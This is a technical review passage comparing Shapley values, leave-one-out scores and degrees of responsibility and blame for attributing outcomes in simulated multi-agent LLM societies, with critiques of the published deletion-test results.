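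Degrees of responsibility, unlike Shapley shares, don't add up to a fixed total. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first case and 6 in the second. With a vote for the opponent as the baseline, each supporter's Shapley share is 1/11 in the first case and 1/6 in the second. Both measures are higher for each supporter in the closer election, but only the degree of responsibility shows that a single supporter could have reversed the result.

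In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) give Suzy and Billy equal responsibility for the broken bottle, even though Suzy's rock hit it first. They hold a group responsible if its members could have avoided the outcome by following different strategies while everyone else kept theirs, and they divide responsibility with the Shapley value. Neither child could have saved the bottle alone, but together they could have, so each gets 1/2. In support, they argue that if two assassins shot the same person at the same moment, each unaware of the other, courts would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first.

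A strategy includes what an agent would do in other circumstances. B's strategy in the backup case is to post the claim if A does not, so this account gives A and B 1/2 each, as the responsive re-run does. The two theories of responsibility thus differ in the same way as the two kinds of replay, in whether they keep the other agents' actions fixed or consider how those agents would have responded. For agents driven by language models, the strategy-based theory has an odd result, since an agent that did nothing gets half of the responsibility for a claim that another agent posted. This would be reasonable in a safety audit but hard to defend in a report of what happened.

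People's judgements of cause are also influenced by what they consider normal behaviour. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes this into account. If the followers' job is to repeat A's announcements, their posts are normal and A's false claim stands out. If their job is to check claims, their failure to check stands out as well. The Shapley shares for the cascade do not depend on which job the followers had.

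### Cause and blame

An agent can cause harm without being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected its action to carry, given what it knew. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

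In the backup case, suppose A's information made the claim 90% likely to be true. A's degree of responsibility for the false claim is still 1, but its degree of blame is 0.1. Chockler and Halpern add that what an agent should have known may be more relevant than what it knew. By that standard, if A had a search tool and instructions to use it, and a search would have exposed the error, its degree of blame would be 1. Assessing blame therefore requires a record of what the agent read and what it could have looked up, which neither kind of replay provides by itself.

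Baier and colleagues draw a related distinction between causal and strategic responsibility. Two players each choose a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice, and they lose if the sides differ. If they lose, either player could have prevented the loss by choosing the other side, so each is causally responsible. Neither could have known which side to choose, so neither alone is strategically responsible. Agents that work in parallel and produce incompatible parts of a program are often in this position.

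The hospital simulation shows how an analyst could combine the two ideas. A clinician should foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest excluding the part of the effect that passes through the AI, which would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame in their example. This figure depends on a judgement about what the clinician could foresee, which the Shapley value does not provide. Chockler and Halpern also leave intentions and the merits of the available alternatives out of their definitions, so their degree of blame is not by itself a moral judgement.

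## Testing Shapley shares on simulated crises

The axioms alone cannot show that Shapley shares are faithful, so the shares have to be tested. Tang and colleagues tested them in three simulated societies. In runs that ended in a crisis, they gave every action a share of the final risk, then deleted the actions with the largest shares and measured how far the risk fell.

### The three simulations

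In EconAgent, the simulated economy, ten agents decide at each step whether to work and how much to consume, and the simulator computes wages, prices and inflation from their decisions. In TwinMarket, the simulated market, ten agents buy, sell or hold ten industry stock indices. In the social network, 20 agents choose whether to post and whether to like, dislike or ignore the posts they see. Liking a post moves an agent's belief towards the belief in the post, and disliking it moves the agent's belief away. If an agent's own post gets more likes than dislikes, its belief becomes more extreme, and agents with extreme beliefs post and react more.

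The outcome measure for the network is the variance of beliefs. For the economy and the market it is a measure of volatility,

Rₜ = 0.94 × Rₜ₋₁ + 0.06 × eₜ₋₁²,

where e is the change in inflation, or in the market's return, from one step to the next. By this measure, steady inflation of 20% adds no risk, while a sudden fall from 20% to 2% adds a lot.

Tang and colleagues collected five runs with an extreme event for each combination of simulation and language model, using five models. They counted one agent's decisions at one step as one action, so an average run had about 340 actions in the economy, 270 in the market and 410 in the network. They replaced each action outside a coalition with a safe action, which was working and consuming 80% in the economy, holding in the market, and doing nothing in the network.

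No agent decides anything during a replay, so the replays need no calls to a language model. This makes it feasible to sample 1,000 joining orders, which takes about 340,000 replays for one run of the economy. The smaller shares are probably less precise here than in the accuracy check, because there are many more actions than the 20 used there.

### What the shares add up to

Under the definition in the paper's appendix, the shares add up to the final risk minus the risk in a run where every action is safe. The main text leaves out this subtraction and gives the total as the final risk.

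The difference matters most in the network. If nobody posts or reacts, beliefs and their variance don't change from the start. So if the variance rises from 0.2 at the start to 0.51 at the end, the shares add up to 0.31.

This affects how Tang and colleagues date the origin of a crisis. They add up the shares step by step and take the first step at which the running total passes 90% of the threshold for an extreme event. The descriptions of the simulators suggest that the threshold applies to the whole risk, not the excess over the all-safe run. With a threshold of 0.5, the running total in the example would have to pass 0.45, which it may never do. Measuring the threshold as an excess too would solve the problem.

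### The five insights

From the totals by time step, agent and type of behaviour, Tang and colleagues draw five general conclusions:

1. Extreme events begin either with early risks that lie dormant or with sudden shocks.
2. A small subset of agents typically drives them.
3. Agents that contribute a lot of risk are often unstable.
4. Agents tend to raise or lower the risk at the same time.
5. A few types of behaviour contribute most of the risk.

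Each conclusion rests on one summary number. The table gives the range of its average across the five language models:

| | Economy | Market | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.03 to 0.22 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Concentration among agents | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Correlation of risk and instability | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.51 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.65 |
| Synchronization | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.73 |
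| Concentration among behaviours | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.65 |

Latency is the fraction of the run that remains after the running total passes the 90% mark. In the economy, the total typically passed it around the middle of the run or earlier, but in the market it did so only near the end. Both simulations use the same risk measure, so the contrast probably reflects a real difference between them. The near-zero latency in the network is less convincing, because a running total that leaves out the initial variance will reach the mark late even if the risk built up gradually.

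A high latency also doesn't prove that the crisis was settled early. If the shares at three successive steps are 12, −6 and 4, and the mark is 9, the running total passes the mark at the first step. But without the last step, the total would end at 6, below the mark.

The second conclusion is too strong. It relies on the Gini coefficient of the absolute values of the agents' contributions. If k of n agents contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, this coefficient is 1 − k/n. Five equal contributors among ten agents would therefore give 0.5, and the network's values correspond to 12 or 13 equal contributors among its 20 agents. Random numbers from a normal distribution around zero would give about 0.37 for ten agents and 0.39 for twenty. Contributions in the network are about as concentrated as random noise, and those in the economy are moderately more concentrated.

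"Instability" in the third conclusion means the standard deviation of an agent's shares over time. Doubling all of an agent's shares doubles both this number and the agent's total contribution, so the two should correlate somewhat however the agents behave. Instability can also be high for an agent that behaves consistently. For example, a trader that places the same order every day can have very different shares from day to day because the market around it changes.

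For the fourth conclusion, Tang and colleagues divide the absolute value of the agents' combined share at each step by the sum of their absolute shares. The result is 1 if all the agents push the risk in the same direction. They treat values above 0.3 as high, but independent random shares would average about 0.32 with ten agents and 0.22 with twenty. The market's agents were therefore no more synchronized than expected by chance, while the network's agents clearly were.

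The fifth conclusion has the best support. The economy has eight types of behaviour, the market ten and the network six. In all three, the concentration is well above what random numbers would give, and roughly what two to four equally important types would produce. But a type's contribution is summed over all its instances, so a type can rank first because it is common rather than dangerous. Dividing by the number of instances would distinguish the two. In the market, the types are the ten indices, with buying and selling combined, so the results identify risky indices but not whether the risk came from buying or selling them.

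### Deleting the most dangerous actions

In the deletion test, Tang and colleagues swapped the three or ten actions with the highest shares for safe ones, replayed the rest, and measured how much the final risk fell. They compared the Shapley value with random scores, two prompted judges that scored the actions from the record, and a method they label AgenTracer. According to the appendix, they replaced the trained AgenTracer model with a leave-one-out score, which is the fall in risk when one action becomes safe. The test therefore directly compares Shapley and leave-one-out scores.

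The table shows the percentage fall in risk after three deletions, with the Shapley result first and the leave-one-out result second. A negative number means risk rose.

| | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude-3-Haiku | Qwen-Plus | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 36.3 / 5.3 | 36.3 / 20.2 | 45.7 / 35.0 | −32.1 / −69.7 | 11.6 / −18.2 |
| Market | 38.2 / 16.6 | 17.0 / 44.9 | 38.2 / 16.6 | 52.8 / 65.1 | 46.2 / 25.5 |
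| Network | 17.9 / 22.2 | 11.9 / 19.0 | 11.9 / 11.1 | 4.6 / 7.4 | 10.4 / 5.9 |

The Shapley value did better than leave-one-out in 10 of the 15 cases with three deletions and in 14 with ten. It beat both judges every time, but the judges saw only tables of figures, such as incomes, orders and likes, and could not replay anything.

The Shapley value has an advantage here, especially in the economy, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because each result averages only five runs and the paper gives no margins of error for this test. In the market, the figures for GPT-4o mini and Claude-3-Haiku after three deletions match to two decimal places for each of the five methods. This is probably a copying error, in which case one of the two sets of figures should not count.

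For Qwen-Plus in the simulated economy, replacing actions with safe ones increased the risk, by 86% for three random actions and by 32% for the three with the highest Shapley shares. The risk measure may explain this. It penalizes sudden changes in inflation, and one agent can cause such a change by switching to the safe level of consumption for a single step, even if that level is safe when every agent chooses it.

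In the network with GPT-4o mini, deleting three random actions out of roughly 400 lowered the risk by 12.2%, and deleting ten lowered it by 15.1%. If the deletions alone had lowered the risk, ten should have had a much larger effect than three. Replaying the run may itself change the outcome, for instance if chance again decides who sees which post. Tang and colleagues chose runs that had ended in an extreme event, so a replay with new random choices would tend to be milder. Replaying the runs with no deletions would show whether this happened.

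### Why leave-one-out can lose

If replays are exact, no method can beat leave-one-out at choosing a single action to delete, because its score is the number the test measures. If the effects of deletions also added up, deleting its top three actions would lower the risk at least as much as deleting any other three. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, however, deleting them lowered the risk by 5.3%, while deleting the three chosen by Shapley shares lowered it by 36.3%. Unless the replays were very noisy, the actions must interact strongly, and this gap is more direct evidence of that than anything in the shares.

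Neither method searches for the best three actions to delete. A developer could delete the action with the highest leave-one-out score, recompute the scores and repeat this twice. That would take about 1,000 replays for a run of the economy, compared with 340,000 for the Shapley shares. The test did not include this method, so it does not show that finding dangerous actions requires Shapley values.

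### Deleting agents instead of actions

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* reports a later deletion test that treats whole agents as the players. The test finds the step in the second half of the run where risk peaks, replaces the highest-ranked agents' actions at that step, and averages the resulting fall in risk over different numbers of replaced agents. It covers the economy, a network of 20 agents, and a network of 1,000 agents, where sampling Shapley values would have taken too long.

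| | Economy, 10 agents | Network, 20 agents | Network, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.524 | 0.153 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 0.517 | 0.153 | 0.008 |
| Aumann–Shapley | 0.516 | 0.153 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.174 | 0.100 | 0.001 |

All three methods were much better than random choice in the economy, and the differences between them were negligible. Replacing the top five of the ten agents lowered the risk by 77.1% with Shapley shares, 76.1% with leave-one-out and 40.0% with random choice. The paper also reports that the three methods agree completely on the top ten agents in the economy, but this is inevitable because the economy has only ten agents. The paper acknowledges that in the smaller network it made little difference which agents the test removed.

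Leave-one-out probably did better here than in the earlier test because each agent could influence only one step and the outcome was a smooth formula of the agents' features. These conditions allowed less interaction than hundreds of actions whose effects accumulate. Lu and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between the two methods in small teams, even though they ran each changed team afresh on new tasks.

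Two other differences mean that the figures from the two economies are not comparable. The earlier test measures risk by the volatility of inflation, while the later one uses a formula that combines factors such as excess demand and strained budgets. The later test also replaces an absent agent with one that does no work and neither consumes nor invests, whereas the safe action of Tang and colleagues is to work and consume 80%. These baselines are nearly opposite, although both studies come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and build on the same simulator.

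### What a deletion test leaves untested

A deletion test uses the same value function, v, as the scores it evaluates. A large fall in risk therefore shows that the shares are a good guide to where v is low, but not that v accurately describes how the society would have behaved.

In the cascade of copied posts, for example, frozen replay gave agent A a share of one quarter. Deleting A's post in the same kind of replay removes one quarter of the posts, so the share looks perfectly accurate, even though none of the four posts would have appeared without A.

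The test also checks only which agent ranks first. In the programming team of a researcher (R), a coder (C) and a reviewer (K), every method ranks the coder first, and deleting the coder lowers the success rate from 1 to 0. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value therefore both pass, although leave-one-out gives the coder a score of 1.0 and the Shapley value gives it 0.683.

### Predicting other coalitions

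A stricter test is to predict the value of a coalition by adding up the shares of its members, then to run that coalition and compare. Leave-one-out scores can make predictions too, by starting from the full team's result and subtracting the score of each absent agent. For the programming team, the predictions are:

| Coalition | Actual success rate | Shapley prediction | Leave-one-out prediction |
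|---|---|---|---|
| R and C | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.7 |
| C and K | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.6 |
| R and K | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| R | 0 | 0.18 | −0.3 |
| K | 0 | 0.13 | −0.4 |

The Shapley predictions are all too high, by 0.22 on average, because each share includes part of the gains an agent makes together with others. The leave-one-out predictions are exact for the three pairs because they are calculated from those pairs' measured results. For single agents they are too low, because the method subtracts some joint gains more than once.

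The exact Shapley calculation uses every coalition in a team this small, so none is left for testing the shares. A larger system allows a proper test. Tang and colleagues evaluated hundreds of thousands of coalitions per run, so they could estimate the shares from half of the joining orders and predict the values of the coalitions in the other half. A simpler check would be to compare the fall in risk after deleting three actions with the sum of their shares.

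Shares that fail this test can still divide the outcome correctly according to the axioms, but nobody should use them to forecast what would happen if several agents or actions were missing. Passing the test would show that the shares summarize v well, but v itself could still be wrong.

### Planted causes

Planting the cause of a loss provides an independent answer to test against. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) did this with a simulated agent that handles payment problems. The agent relies on messages from several financial systems, and it can lose money if a message arrives late, twice or not at all. Sharma took cases that the agent handled without loss, added known faults and confirmed that a loss appeared. Sharma also added harmless faults, because in an earlier version without them, a rule that always named the earliest message as the cause was right every time.

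The table shows how often three methods identified the planted faults, and the average number of replays they needed to diagnose an episode:

| Method | One fault | Two faults, both needed | Two faults, either sufficient | Replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one fault at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

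Repairing one fault at a time is a leave-one-out method, so it misses both faults when either alone is enough to cause the loss. The Shapley value finds both. Searching for the smallest set of repairs that prevents the loss also finds both, with less than 1% of the replays. Shapley shares are worth the extra computation only if someone needs to divide the loss among the faults, not just prevent it.

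These results come from scripted agents without a language model, so every replay is exact. In a sample without planted causes, interactions between faults mattered in 27.8% of episodes where faults changed the loss. Cases where no single repair had any effect made up only 5.6%.

The experiment also shows that losses can be attributed to the wrong cause when the true cause is not among the players. A method that considered only the agent's decisions attributed to the agent all $114,383 of the losses that faulty messages had caused. Tang and colleagues also include only the agents' actions as players. The simulator's rule that likes make an agent's belief more extreme is not a player, so it cannot receive a share of the polarization, however much it contributes.

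### Letting the agents decide again

*Causal Agent Replay* tests Shapley shares with responsive re-runs of a single agent's steps. Steps in the coalition keep their recorded actions, and the agent decides every other step again. The agent's own behavior serves as the baseline, so no expert has to choose a safe action. In one synthetic test, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. The exact shares are 0.455, 0.455 and 0, and the sampled estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

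Responsive re-runs can mislead if the analyst changes one step and lets the agent redo everything after it. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with four steps that each produce a 0 or a 1:

- Step 1 is a coin toss with no effect on the outcome.
- Step 2 is a coin toss that stands for retrieving a piece of information.
- Step 3 is another coin toss with no effect.
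- Step 4 copies step 2 with a probability of 90% and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. Suppose both are 1 in the recorded run, so the outcome is 1. Redoing the run from step 2 lowers the expected outcome to 0.5. Redoing it from step 1 has the same effect, because that also repeats the coin toss at step 2. Step 1 therefore appears to be as important as step 2, even though it doesn't affect the outcome.

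Mahale avoids this by reusing the original random draws for the later steps, which isolates the effect of the changed step. Irrelevant steps then always score 0, but so does the decisive step in about one run in ten. If step 4 originally did the opposite of step 2, it does the opposite again when step 2 is changed, so the average of the two is always 0.5. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant.

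The Shapley value handles this example well if it is calculated over individual steps, as in *Causal Agent Replay*. The expected outcome is 0.5 with no step held fixed, 0.95 with step 2 fixed, 0.75 with step 4 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Step 2 therefore gets 0.35, step 4 gets 0.15, and the two irrelevant steps get 0 because fixing them never changes the expected outcome.

Similar tests are possible for simulated crises, though Tang and colleagues did not plant known causes in theirs, and their agents did not make new decisions after an action was changed. A researcher could instruct one trader to sell in a panic and check whether its actions receive the largest shares. The researcher could also ban the trader or behaviour with the largest share, run the market many times from the start, and compare the number of crashes with the number after a random ban. Tang and colleagues suggest restricting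 high-risk agents and behaviours to prevent disasters, and only the second kind of test can show whether the remaining traders would cause the crash anyway.
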